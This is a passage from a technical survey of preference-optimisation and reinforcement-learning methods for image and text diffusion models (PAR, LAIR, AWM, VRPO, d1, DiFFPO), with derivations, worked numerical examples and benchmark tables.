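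Lee and colleagues use the identity in the opposite direction in their method, DAV. The exponentiated soft advantage is the ratio of the optimal step to the current model's step, so they use it as an importance weight. DAV draws several candidates for $x_{t-1}$, keeps them in proportion to these weights, and then trains the model to imitate the paths it found. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the aesthetic score rose from 5.40 to 8.04, compared with 6.83 for DDPO. ImageReward stayed at about its original level with DAV but dropped sharply with DDPO. The approximate values were evidently good enough to guide the search, although this only requires them to rank candidates reasonably well.

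### Group means, shared advantages and standard deviations

GRPO-style methods do not estimate the value of intermediate states. They give every step the same advantage, using the group's mean reward as the baseline. As an estimate of the log-ratio, this advantage has several errors, which the following calculation separates.

Suppose the reference model generates four images with equal probability, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and $-1$, and $\beta=1$. The soft value of the prompt is

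$$\log\frac{e^1+e^0+e^0+e^{-1}}{4}=0.24$$

so the true targets are $0.76$, $-0.24$, $-0.24$ and $-1.24$. The group mean is zero, which makes each target 0.24 too high.

This constant cancels in a pairwise loss, as $\beta\log Z(c)$ does in DPO. A regression compares each log-ratio with its target separately, so the constant stays. The model cannot simply raise all four log-ratios by 0.24 either, since its probabilities must sum to one. Fitting the targets by least squares under that constraint gives a compromise:

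| Reward | True log-ratio | Reward minus group mean | Least-squares fit to the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 0 | $-0.24$ | 0 | $-0.15$ |
| 0 | $-0.24$ | 0 | $-0.15$ |
| $-1$ | $-1.24$ | $-1$ | $-1.06$ |

The gaps between neighbouring rewards were both 1 and are now 0.81 and 0.91, so an error that looked like a shift has changed the preferences.

The error in the baseline also changes during training, because the soft value is an average over the reference model's images, while an online method computes the mean over images from its current policy. Once the model has reached the optimum in this example, its mean reward is 0.46, so the baseline that started 0.24 too low is now 0.22 too high. The errors grow with a weaker penalty. At $\beta=0.1$ the soft value is 0.86, so the best image has a true log-ratio of 1.39, which means its probability rises to four times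 its original value, or nearly 1. Subtracting the group mean would set the target log-ratio at 10, or 22,000 times the original probability.

Giving every step the same advantage is a separate problem. In the table of paths, the path that goes through A and then takes the worse step receives $+1.5$ for both steps, although the second step lowered the expected reward. If a method used the final advantage as the log-ratio target for each of 50 steps, the log-ratio for the whole path would be 50 times too large.

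In an ordinary policy gradient, sharing one advantage across all steps causes no bias. The gradient of a step's log-probability averages to zero over the choices available at that step, so any part of the reward that the step did not influence adds noise to each update but cancels on average. A method can therefore use the final advantage as a weight even where that advantage could not serve as a target.

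Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the strength of the penalty from prompt to prompt. If $(r-\text{mean})/\text{std}$ is the target log-ratio, the standard deviation takes the place of $\beta$. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and $-1$ become $1.41$, 0, 0 and $-1.41$, and so do rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and $-0.01$. In the second case, the model would have to make the best image about four times as probable because of a difference that may be only noise in the reward model.

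In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) leave out this division. They cite earlier work on language models with right-or-wrong rewards, where very easy and very hard prompts have too much influence because their standard deviations are small. At a success rate of 95%, a failure gets an advantage of $-4.4$, compared with $-1$ at a success rate of 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this distortion, but the penalty strength then depends on which prompts are in the batch.

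### Proximal Advantage Regression

Choi and colleagues propose an objective that fits the log-ratio to the advantage directly. Proximal Advantage Regression (PAR) compares the trained model with the old policy and keeps a separate penalty towards the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_{\text{old}}}\Big[-\tfrac12\,\bar\rho\,\big(A-\log\rho\big)^2\Big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),\qquad A=\frac{\eta}{\beta}\big(r-\text{mean}(r)\big)$$

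Here $\rho=p_\theta(x_0\mid c)/p_{\text{old}}(x_0\mid c)$ is the endpoint ratio to the old policy, and $\bar\rho$ is the same number treated as a constant when computing gradients. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of each round's step.

With exact likelihoods, the best model after one round is

$$p_{\text{new}}\;\propto\;\big(p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)^{\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}}\;p_{\text{old}}^{\,\frac{1}{1+\eta}}$$

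The first factor is the KL-regularised optimum, so each round moves the old policy part of the way towards it. With $\eta=1$, every round covers half the remaining distance in log-probability. In the four-image example, starting from the reference model, the log-ratios after one round are $0.44$, $-0.06$, $-0.06$ and $-0.56$. The log-ratios of images with neighbouring rewards differ by 0.5 after the first round, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, approaching 1. Without the penalty, these gaps would keep growing by 1 per round.

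PAR is a regression and uses the group mean, yet in theory the wrong baseline does no harm. The factor $\bar\rho$ is responsible. The gradient of the squared term is

$$\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho\,(A-\log\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\big]=\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[(A-\log\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\big]$$

and a constant added to $A$ contributes nothing, because $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. In the published proof, the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one absorbs the baseline. Removing $\bar\rho$ would bring back the distortion in the table above.

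Another objective in the same paper, proximal exact policy gradient (PEPG), also has this gradient. It multiplies $\rho$ by $A-\log\bar\rho$. Choi and colleagues note that the two objectives share an optimality condition. Given the same ratio estimates, both should produce the same model apart from random variation.

In practice, the method has no exact likelihoods, so it estimates $\log\rho$ from velocity errors on the finished image. The argument about the baseline then no longer holds exactly, because the gradient of an ELBO includes the gradient of the ELBO gap and so does not average to zero over the model's own samples. Adding a positive constant to every advantage now pushes the model to close the gap, and adding a negative one pushes it to widen the gap. *DiPOD* adds 0.05 to help close the gap.

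An estimate of $\log\rho$ that is off by a constant factor does less damage. When training converges, the new and old policies coincide, so $\log\rho$ is zero whatever the factor, and the error in this term affects only how fast training converges. The policy it converges to depends on the penalty towards the reference model, which must also be estimated well.

### Diffusion LAIR

Wang and colleagues released Diffusion LAIR (listwise advantage-weighted implicit reward) in May 2026. It trains offline on lists of images for one prompt that a reward model has already scored. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns the $N$ rewards into weights:

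$$p_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j/\tau)},\qquad w_i=p_i-\frac1N$$

The weights sum to zero, with good images above and bad ones below. The loss for one prompt is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LAIR}}=\mathbb E\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,s_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i^2\right]$$

where $s_i$ is one random term of the denoising-error estimate for image $i$. The first sum raises $s_i$ for good images and lowers it for bad ones, while the second keeps it from growing without limit. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives

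$$s_i^*=\frac{N\,w_i}{2\lambda}$$

Every image therefore has a finite target. Diffusion-DPO has no finite target when the same image in a pair is always labelled as preferred, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Wang and colleagues write that LAIR better preserves ranking structure and reward spacing. The four-image example tests this claim with the temperature and $\beta$ both set to 1, and the last column uses $2\lambda=1$. The example is an unpublished calculation.

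| Reward | KL-regularised log-ratio | LAIR weight $w_i$ | LAIR target $s_i^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| 0 | $-0.24$ | $-0.05$ | $-0.21$ |
| 0 | $-0.24$ | $-0.05$ | $-0.21$ |
| $-1$ | $-1.24$ | $-0.18$ | $-0.71$ |

LAIR preserves the order of the rewards but not their relative spacing. Both reward gaps were 1, and LAIR makes the upper gap 2.7 times the lower one. Changing $\lambda$ cannot correct this because it rescales all the targets together. Even with a perfect estimate of the endpoint ratio, LAIR would not lead to the KL-regularised optimum for the given rewards.

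The reason is that the identity uses the logarithm of $p^*/p_{\text{ref}}$, while $Nw_i$ in the example is the ratio minus one, because $Np_i$ equals the ratio. The two nearly agree when the reward differences are small compared with $\tau$; at $\tau=10$, the upper gap would be only 1.1 times the lower one. At low temperatures, almost all the positive weight goes to the best image. With two images, the target margin is $\tanh\big((r_1-r_2)/2\tau\big)/\lambda$, which levels off as the reward gap grows, whereas the KL-regularised margin increases in proportion to the gap.

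Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the model can stray from the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p^*\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{N}{2\lambda\,\eta}$$

(This $\eta$ is a scale factor unrelated to PAR's step size.) The proof is short: if an implicit reward varies by at most $\Delta$, reweighting the reference model by $\exp(S/\eta)$ changes it by a divergence of at most $\Delta/\eta$. The difficulty is in getting from the list to the model, which takes these assumptions:

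- The denoising-error estimate equals $\eta$ times the true log-ratio, so the ELBO gaps and the choice of timestep weighting do not matter.
- The implicit reward extends from the few images in the list to everything the reference model can generate, without a wider range than it has on the list.
- The trained model matches $\tilde p^*$, the distribution that results from this reweighting.

The paper describes the bound as a surrogate that provides intuition, not an exact guarantee. The published settings make it very loose. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, $\lambda=0.00025$ and lists have up to 30 images, so with $\eta=1$ the upper limit on the divergence is 60,000. By comparison, a model that generated only the best one in a million of the reference model's images would have a divergence of about 14.

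Some targets cannot be reached with the same settings. In a list of 30 with one clear winner, the winner's target is about 58,000. Even if the code sums the squared error over all 16,384 numbers of the compressed image, with a timestep weight of 1, reaching this target requires lowering the error by 3.5 per number. A network that always predicted zero noise would have an error of about 1 per number, and no error can fall below zero. Unless the code uses a much larger timestep weight, the formula for $s_i^*$ gives the direction of training but not its end point. The quadratic term still matters in practice, since dividing $\lambda$ by five lowered the PickScore from 21.99 to 21.32, and multiplying it by five lowered the score to 21.73.

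Training used Pick-a-Pic v2, whose roughly one million pairs contain about 59,000 distinct prompts, so many prompts have several images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LAIR's PickScore for a standard set of test prompts was 21.99, compared with 21.74 for InPO and 21.50 for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, the three methods' PickScores were within 0.08, and MaPO and InPO had better aesthetic scores than LAIR. The GenEval score rose from 42.4 to 51.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 55.1 to 59.2 on SDXL, although SDXL became worse at counting.

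LAIR learned from PickScore's own ratings, while the released Diffusion-DPO model learned from human choices, so part of the PickScore gain may come from the labels. The ablations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 hold more constant. RankDPO, a loss based only on the ranking, ran in the same training code:

| Training signal | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| RankDPO | 21.64 | 0.40 |
| LAIR with equally spaced rewards | 21.73 | 0.58 |
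| LAIR with only the winner marked | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| LAIR, $\tau=0.01$ | 21.94 | 0.77 |
| LAIR, $\tau=0.05$ | 21.99 | 0.81 |
| LAIR, $\tau=1$ | 21.98 | 0.80 |

Knowing only the winner gives most of the benefit, and the actual rewards add a little more. Equally spaced rewards did poorly, but that run also changed how much weight the loss puts on the best image, so it does not show that spacing is crucial. Spreading 30 ranks evenly between 0 and 1 at $\tau=0.05$ gives each image about half the weight of the one above it, so the winner receives only about half the total.

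Increasing the maximum list length from two images to 30 raised LAIR's PickScore only from 21.89 to 21.95 on 100 test prompts. LAIR's advantage over Diffusion-DPO therefore probably comes more from the scored labels and the regression loss than from comparing many images at once.

### Advantage Weighted Matching

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) uses the advantage as a weight, never as a target. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduce the method in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, where they first examine what DDPO's transition probabilities train the network to do.

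The log-probability of a denoising step from $x_t$ to the next, slightly less noisy sample $x_s$ is, up to constants, minus the squared distance between $x_s$ and the predicted mean. The mean is a linear function of the network's score estimate, so when DDPO raises the log-probability of a step, it fits the score estimate to a target computed from $x_s$ and $x_t$. Ordinary diffusion training does the same with the clean image $x_0$ in place of $x_s$.

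The proof has three parts:

1. For an ideal model and very small steps, the sampler produces pairs $(x_s,x_t)$ with the same distribution as the forward process does. Maximising the average log-probability of a step then has the same solution as fitting the score to $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_s)$.
2. Given $x_t$ and $x_0$, the average of this noisy target over all possible $x_s$ is the clean target $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_0)$. Both targets therefore lead to the same ideal network.
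3. Around that average, the noisy target has additional variance in every coordinate:

$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big)}$$

For data from $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and a step from $t=0.5$ to $s=0.45$, the clean target has a variance of 2 given $x_t$, and $\kappa$ adds 8.1. With a shorter step, to $s=0.49$, $\kappa$ adds 48. However, the theorem compares only single targets. A sampler with shorter steps produces more targets, each with fresh noise, so averaging over the path offsets part of the added variance.

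The same argument applies to training with advantages. The advantage depends only on $x_0$ and the prompt, so averaging over $x_s$ leaves it unchanged. At the moment of sampling, DDPO's gradient for one noise level therefore equals, up to a positive factor, the gradient of the clean denoising error weighted by the advantage. In ordinary pretraining on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, Xue and colleagues also found that noisy targets gave consistently worse images than clean targets with the same network, settings and amount of training.

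The equality holds only if the sampler adds noise at the same rate as the forward process, which the first step of the proof requires. In Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, this means $\kappa=\sqrt2$ (this $\kappa$ is different from the one in the variance above). With less noise, pairs of neighbouring states have a different distribution than under the forward process. The network must also be close to an ideal denoiser of its own outputs. Once an ELBO gap appears, DDPO still gives the exact reward gradient for its sampler on the first update after sampling, but the weighted denoising error does not.

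AWM trains on the clean target directly. It generates a group of images with any sampler, computes advantages with a standard deviation taken over the batch, adds fresh noise to the finished images and follows the gradient

$$-A_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\|^2\Big]$$

Training lowers the velocity error on good images, as in pretraining, and raises it on bad ones. Xue and colleagues report that this method reached Flow-GRPO's scores with up to 34 times less computation.

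AWM needs no endpoint ratio because it updates the model once per batch. The trained model and the old policy are then the same network, so their ratio is exactly one. The code contains a ratio, the exponential of the negative error minus a frozen copy of that negative error, but its value is always one and only its gradient matters. The penalty against drifting is the squared difference between the velocities of the trained model and a reference model that follows it as a moving average, so it needs no likelihood ratio either.

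Xue and colleagues also tested an off-policy version, in which a moving average of the model generates the images. It needs an estimate of the ratio, which it computes from velocity errors, as FPO does. The off-policy version was competitive but ended slightly below the on-policy one.

Avoiding the ratio removes errors in its size but not in its gradient, because AWM still treats a change in velocity error as a change in log-likelihood. Its experiments also use $w(t)=t$, which worked better than the ELBO weighting but gives errors at low noise the least weight, whereas the ELBO weighting gives them the most. The update is a reward-weighted form of pretraining that only roughly approximates the gradient of the likelihood.

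Negative advantages are also still a problem. At a given noisy state, the weighted error is a quadratic function of the predicted velocity, and its leading coefficient is the average advantage of the images that could have produced that state. If that average is negative, the weighted error has no minimum and keeps falling as the prediction gets worse. AWM relies on taking one step per batch and on its velocity penalty to keep the model from moving too far in that direction.

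## Random error in the estimate and the cost of reducing it

A denoising-error estimate is an average over noise levels and noise samples, and training usually draws only one of each. A single draw gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two models' ELBOs. (Taking more draws does not reduce the ELBO gap.) But DPO passes this estimate through $-\log\sigma$ and PPO passes it through an exponential. Both functions are curved, so their average over noisy inputs differs from their value at the average input, which turns random error in the estimate into systematic error.

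### Noise inside a curved function

Let $s$ be the true DPO score of a pair, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two outputs' ELBO differences. Suppose training sees an unbiased estimate $\hat s$ with variance $v$. The second derivative of $-\log\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so for small $v$

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log\sigma(\hat s)\big]\approx-\log\sigma(s)+\frac v2\,\sigma(s)\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)$$

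At $s=0$ and $v=1$ the extra term is 0.125, compared with an exact figure of 0.113 for normally distributed noise. The same effect loosens Diffusion-DPO's bound when Jensen's inequality moves the average over timesteps outside the logarithm.

The effect on the gradient matters more. DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-s)$, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further influence. Noise in the score $s$ makes this weight noisy too. The following calculation gives the average weight for a pair with a true score of 4. Researchers measured the two largest variances used here while training a language model, as described below.

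| Variance of the score | Average weight at $s=4$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.028 |
| 44 | 0.28 |
| 2,184 | 0.47 |

A pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, so in the last row the loss gives almost the same weight to a pair the model has learned as to one it has not yet trained on.

The variance of the score grows with the square of $\beta$. The score is the difference in denoising error multiplied by $\beta/2$, which is 50 for the Diffusion-DPO setting $\beta=100$ and 1,000 for $\beta=2000$. If single-draw differences have a standard deviation of 0.002, the scores have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, and variances of 0.01 and 4.

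Suppose the log-ratio estimate used in PPO equals the true log-ratio plus zero-mean normal noise of variance $v$. The estimated ratio is then on average $e^{v/2}$ times the true ratio, which is 13% too large at $v=0.25$ and 65% too large at $v=1$. The variance differs between outputs, and the advantages of those with noisier estimates get more weight. If $v$ were the same for every sample in a batch, the noise would only make the updates larger on average. The exact transition ratio in DDPO also varies from sample to sample, but its logarithm has a negative mean that offsets the inflation. The noise in an unbiased log-ratio estimate has zero mean, so the inflation remains.

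### The same noise for both models

The estimate is a difference between two errors, and the variance of a difference depends on how the two move together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

Some noise samples make an image hard to denoise for any network. If both models receive the same noisy image, most of this shared difficulty cancels.

In the one-dimensional example, let the reference model be the ideal denoiser for $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the trained model the ideal denoiser for $\mathcal N(m,1)$. For the output $x=2$ and a noise level where $\alpha_t^2=\sigma_t^2=\tfrac12$, the squared noise errors are $\tfrac14(2-\epsilon)^2$ for the reference model and $\tfrac14(2-m-\epsilon)^2$ for the trained model. If both use the same $\epsilon$, subtracting the second error from the first cancels the $\epsilon^2$ terms and leaves $m(4-m-2\epsilon)/4$.

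| Shift $m$ | Average difference | Variance, same noise | Variance, separate noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.0025 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

At $m=0.1$, using separate noise gives a standard deviation 15 times the quantity being estimated, while using the same noise gives one about half that quantity.

Sharing noise is just as important for the ratio to the old policy. On the first update the two networks are identical, so using the same noise for both gives an estimated ratio of exactly 1. With separate noise and $v=0.25$, about 69% of the estimated ratios would fall outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

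Shared noise also makes the bias in DPO less harmful. The variance is zero when the trained model equals the reference model and tends to grow as they move apart, so the extra term in the loss weakly pulls the trained model towards the reference model.

### How a masked diffusion model assigns a likelihood to text

The most detailed work on this random error concerns diffusion language models, which add noise by masking tokens. At noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, the forward process masks each token of a response with probability $t$ and leaves the prompt visible. The network takes the partly masked response as input and outputs a probability for every possible token at each masked position. To generate text, the sampler starts with every response token masked and reveals them gradually. When it moves from level $t$ to a lower level $s$, it reveals each masked token with probability $(t-s)/t$.

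For a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, with $y_t$ its partly hidden version, the ELBO is

$$\text{ELBO}_\theta(y\mid c)=\mathbb E_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac1t\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(y^i\mid y_t,c)\right]$$

The factor $1/t$ compensates for the smaller number of hidden tokens at low noise. Another version chooses a number $l$ uniformly from 1 to $L$, hides exactly $l$ tokens and replaces $1/t$ with $L/l$. It has the same average but varies less. Suppose the network gives every hidden token a log-probability of $-1$, whatever else is visible. Hiding exactly $l$ tokens then yields $-L$ on every draw. Hiding tokens independently also yields $-L$ on average, but with infinite variance, because $1/t$ is very large in the rare draws near $t=0$ that hide a token.

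The second version is the average log-probability of the text over all possible orders in which the sampler can reveal its tokens one at a time. If the sampler picks its order at random, the log-likelihood is instead the log of the average probability. If a two-token text has probability 0.2 when the left token comes first and 0.05 when the right one does, its log-likelihood is $\log 0.125=-2.08$ and its ELBO is $-2.30$. The two are equal only if every order gives the text the same probability.

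LLaDA's usual decoding often reveals the tokens with the highest predicted probability first and works through the response in blocks, rather than picking the order at random. The estimate therefore refers to a different sampler from the one people use, as with the ODE sampler for images.

### LLaDA 1.5: four noisy ELBOs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, apply DPO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct and analyse what random masking does to the loss. Their preference score combines four estimated ELBOs, for the preferred response $y^w$ and the rejected response $y^l$ under each model:

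$$\hat s=\beta\big(\hat B_\theta(y^w)-\hat B_{\text{ref}}(y^w)\big)-\beta\big(\hat B_\theta(y^l)-\hat B_{\text{ref}}(y^l)\big)$$

Each $\hat B$ averages over $n_t$ noise levels with $n_y$ masked copies at each, for a total of $n=n_tn_y$ draws. The main theorem bounds the damage by the variance of this score:

$$|\text{bias of the loss}|\le\mathbb E\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big],\qquad \text{added variance of the loss}\le4\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big]$$

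The averages run over preference pairs, and the added variance is per pair, so a batch of $m$ pairs divides it by $m$. The proof uses the fact that the slope of $\log\sigma$ never exceeds 1, so a change in the score cannot produce a larger change in the loss. (A lemma leading up to the theorem omits a minus sign in the bias, which does no harm because the proof bounds the absolute value.)

The published bounds on bias and variance can both be tightened. A function whose slope is at most 1 cannot increase variance, so the factor of 4 in the variance bound is unnecessary. The curvature of $\log\sigma$ is at most one quarter, which limits the bias to $\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)/8$. This limit is tighter than the published one whenever the variance is below 64. At a variance of 1, for example, it is 0.125, while the published limit is 1.

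Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), combines three measures:

- It takes more draws. The variance of each ELBO estimate falls in proportion to $1/n$, and the default is $n=8$.
- It spends every draw on a different noise level. If $V_t$ is the variance between noise levels and $V_y$ the average variance between masked copies at one level, the estimate has variance $V_t/n_t+V_y/(n_tn_y)$. Extra copies at the same level reduce only the second term, so for a fixed $n$ the best choice is $n_t=n$ and $n_y=1$.
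- It gives the trained model and the reference model the same noise levels and the same masks. This lowers the variance of the score if the two models' estimates are positively correlated, as they should be for two versions of one network.

None of these measures biases the score. Zhu and colleagues call the last one antithetic sampling, although that term usually means pairing draws whose errors are in opposite directions.

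The measures were tested separately. The gradient variance in this table comes from one layer of the network, because storing full gradients would have taken too much memory.

| Noise levels × masks | Same masks for both models | Score variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
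| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Sharing the masks reduces the score variance about a thousandfold, which implies a correlation of about 0.999 between the two models' ELBO estimates. Without sharing, and with the $\beta$ of 0.2 used in training, each ELBO estimate would have a standard deviation of about 117 if all four contributed equally to the score variance, which is enough noise to hide any realistic difference between two responses.

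The measured variance falls faster than the theory predicts. Going from one draw to eight should reduce the variance from 44.0 to 5.5, but the measured value is 1.0. A few extreme draws may dominate the 44.0 figure, which comes from 128 pairs with eight repetitions each. The two settings may also have used different checkpoints of the trained model, whose distance from the reference model affects the variance.

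Separate masks hurt the benchmark scores much less than would be expected from the variance, and produced the best score on Arena-Hard, which compares answers to open-ended questions. The likely reason is that DPO uses the estimated preference score only to weight the gradient. With extreme noise, that weight jumps between 0 and 1 and averages nearly one half, so training still raises the ELBO of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. But the weight no longer reduces updates on pairs the model has already learned. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that separate masks expose the model to more varied data. This is doubtful, because the trained network learns from four masked copies of each response whether the masks are shared or separate, and only the reference model receives different ones.

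Sharing draws between the trained and reference models cannot remove all the random error in the gradient. The reference model has no trainable parameters, so its noise cannot offset the noise in the trained model's gradient. Only more draws or a better allocation of them can reduce this remaining error. This helps explain why the run with one shared draw had a noisier gradient than the run with four separate draws, even though its score variance was fifty times smaller.

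The final model, LLaDA 1.5, comes from one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. Setting its results beside those of the one-draw run separates the effect of preference training from that of the additional draws:

| Benchmark | LLaDA | DPO, one draw | LLaDA 1.5, eight draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 42.2 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
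| HumanEval (code) | 49.4 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| MBPP (code) | 41.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.2 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended questions) | 10.0 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| AlignBench (Chinese-language alignment) | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

About two thirds of the gain on GSM8K required the extra draws, but most of the gain on Arena-Hard did not. With one draw, the model scored slightly lower than LLaDA on three benchmarks. Some differences are small in absolute terms. HumanEval has 164 problems, so one more correct solution adds 0.6 points. LLaDA 1.5 gained little on broader knowledge tests, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 37.0 to 35.7.

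Eight draws require 32 network evaluations per preference pair, 16 of them with gradients. Training took about 405 H100 GPU hours, which Zhu and colleagues put at less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. They did not compare this with eight passes over the data with one draw each, which would use the same computation and show whether averaging draws within an update is better than taking more updates.

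### d1: one pass with every token hidden

Reinforcement learning for text normally needs a likelihood ratio for every token. When a diffusion language model reveals a token, it gives an exact probability for that token, but the probability depends on the tokens already visible. If the sampler reveals 256 tokens one by one, recomputing these probabilities under the updated model takes 256 evaluations with gradients per response.

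d1, a 2025 method for training diffusion language models to reason, avoids this with a mean-field approximation. It hides the whole response, evaluates the network once and reads off the probability of each token given only the prompt. As Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DiFFPO*, describe it, the estimate uses no random masks of the response, so random masking adds no noise to the ratio. The price is that it treats the tokens as independent.

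Suppose a user asks for a large American city and the old policy generates "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. After an update, the probability of "New York" is 0.8, so the true ratio is $0.8/0.5=1.6$. The whole change is in the first token, because "York" always follows "New". But when both tokens are hidden, the probability of each rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The mean-field approximation multiplies the two token ratios, so it counts the same change twice and gives $1.6\times1.6=2.56$ for the whole answer.

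The approximation can also miss a change entirely. If a model writes two letters independently, each A or B with equal probability, and training teaches it to make them match, the probability of AA doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. But when both letters are hidden, each still has probability 0.5, so the estimated ratio stays at 1. This is a serious limitation for reasoning, where earlier steps are meant to determine later ones. The d1 objective evaluates the network only on fully hidden responses, so it can improve predictions from partly visible text only through the shared weights.

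Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence between the true token probabilities and the mean-field ones on 100 prompts per dataset and found that it grew steadily during decoding. The first token's probability is exact because no tokens precede it, while each later token has more context that the approximation ignores.

### DiFFPO: adding one intermediate state

DiFFPO treats the approximation as a separate surrogate policy that shares the model's parameters but has probabilities that are easier to compute. Training improves the surrogate, and a theorem limits how far the model's average reward can fall below the surrogate's. If rewards lie between 0 and $M$ and the divergence from the surrogate to the model is at most $\varepsilon^2$ for all parameters, the gap is at most $\sqrt2\,M\varepsilon$. This guarantee is weak for whole responses. At a divergence of 0.5, or about 0.002 per token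 for 256 tokens, the bound reaches $M$ and no longer rules out any gap.

To bring the surrogate closer to the model, DiFFPO picks a random decoding step $\tau$. Like d1, it computes the probabilities of tokens revealed up to that step from the prompt alone, but it computes those of later tokens from the partly revealed response at step $\tau$. This takes two evaluations per response instead of one. In the "New York" example, $\tau$ falls between the two tokens half the time, and "York" then correctly gets a ratio of 1.

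Zhao and colleagues prove that this approximation is, on average, at least as close to the true probabilities as d1's, provided that a more recent state of the response always gives a better prediction than an older one. This assumption is plausible on average, but a misleading token could violate it in a particular response. The improvement is also partial. If the sampler reveals one token per step, a short calculation shows that a token's estimated probability reflects, on average, only a third of the tokens that were visible when it was revealed. Choosing $\tau$ at random also reintroduces some random error.

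The responses come from the real model and not from the surrogate, so DiFFPO adds an importance weight for each token:

$$\min\left(C,\;\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt, response at the chosen step})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt, response just before it appeared})}\right)$$

For tokens revealed before $\tau$, the numerator uses only the prompt. The cap $C$ prevents a few large weights from dominating. In the example with everything hidden, "York" gets a weight of 0.5, which reduces the double counting. As in DDPO, the method uses weights for single tokens instead of the product over the whole path that an exact correction would need.

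The table shows accuracy after training LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with responses of up to 256 tokens:

| Method | Countdown | Sudoku | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.36 | 7.37 | 75.89 | 34.20 |
| d1 | 34.38 | 24.51 | 79.23 | 35.60 |
| With an intermediate state | 44.53 | 29.74 | 81.05 | 35.80 |
| With the importance weight as well | 48.83 | 43.21 | 83.47 | 36.40 |

The gains over d1 are largest on the two puzzles, which fits the criticism, since each entry in a Sudoku grid depends heavily on the others. For both methods, the figures are the best results across five random seeds and several checkpoints, so they don't measure typical performance.

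The choice between these estimates depends on how many evaluations of the trained model a developer can afford per response:

| Estimate | Evaluations with gradients | Random error | Main systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO, one draw | 1 | Large | ELBO gap |
| ELBO, eight draws | 8 | Smaller | ELBO gap |
| d1 | 1 | None from masking the response | Ignores all revealed tokens |
| DiFFPO | 2 | From the random step | Ignores some revealed tokens |
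| Every decoding step | One per step | None, for a stored path | Leaves out the choice of which token to reveal |

The last row still has an error because the decoding order also depends on the network. After an update, a sampler that always reveals the most confident token might choose a different position, and a ratio of token probabilities does not include this change.

### Training on single responses

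VRPO needs two responses to the same prompt. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapt the Kahneman–Tversky method to diffusion language models, as Diffusion-KTO did for images. Their method, ELBO-KTO, learns from single responses that someone has marked as good or bad. With $\hat r$ for the estimated ELBO difference between trained and reference model, the loss for one response is

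$$\lambda\Big(1-\sigma\big(\beta\,y\,[\hat r-\hat b]\big)\Big)$$

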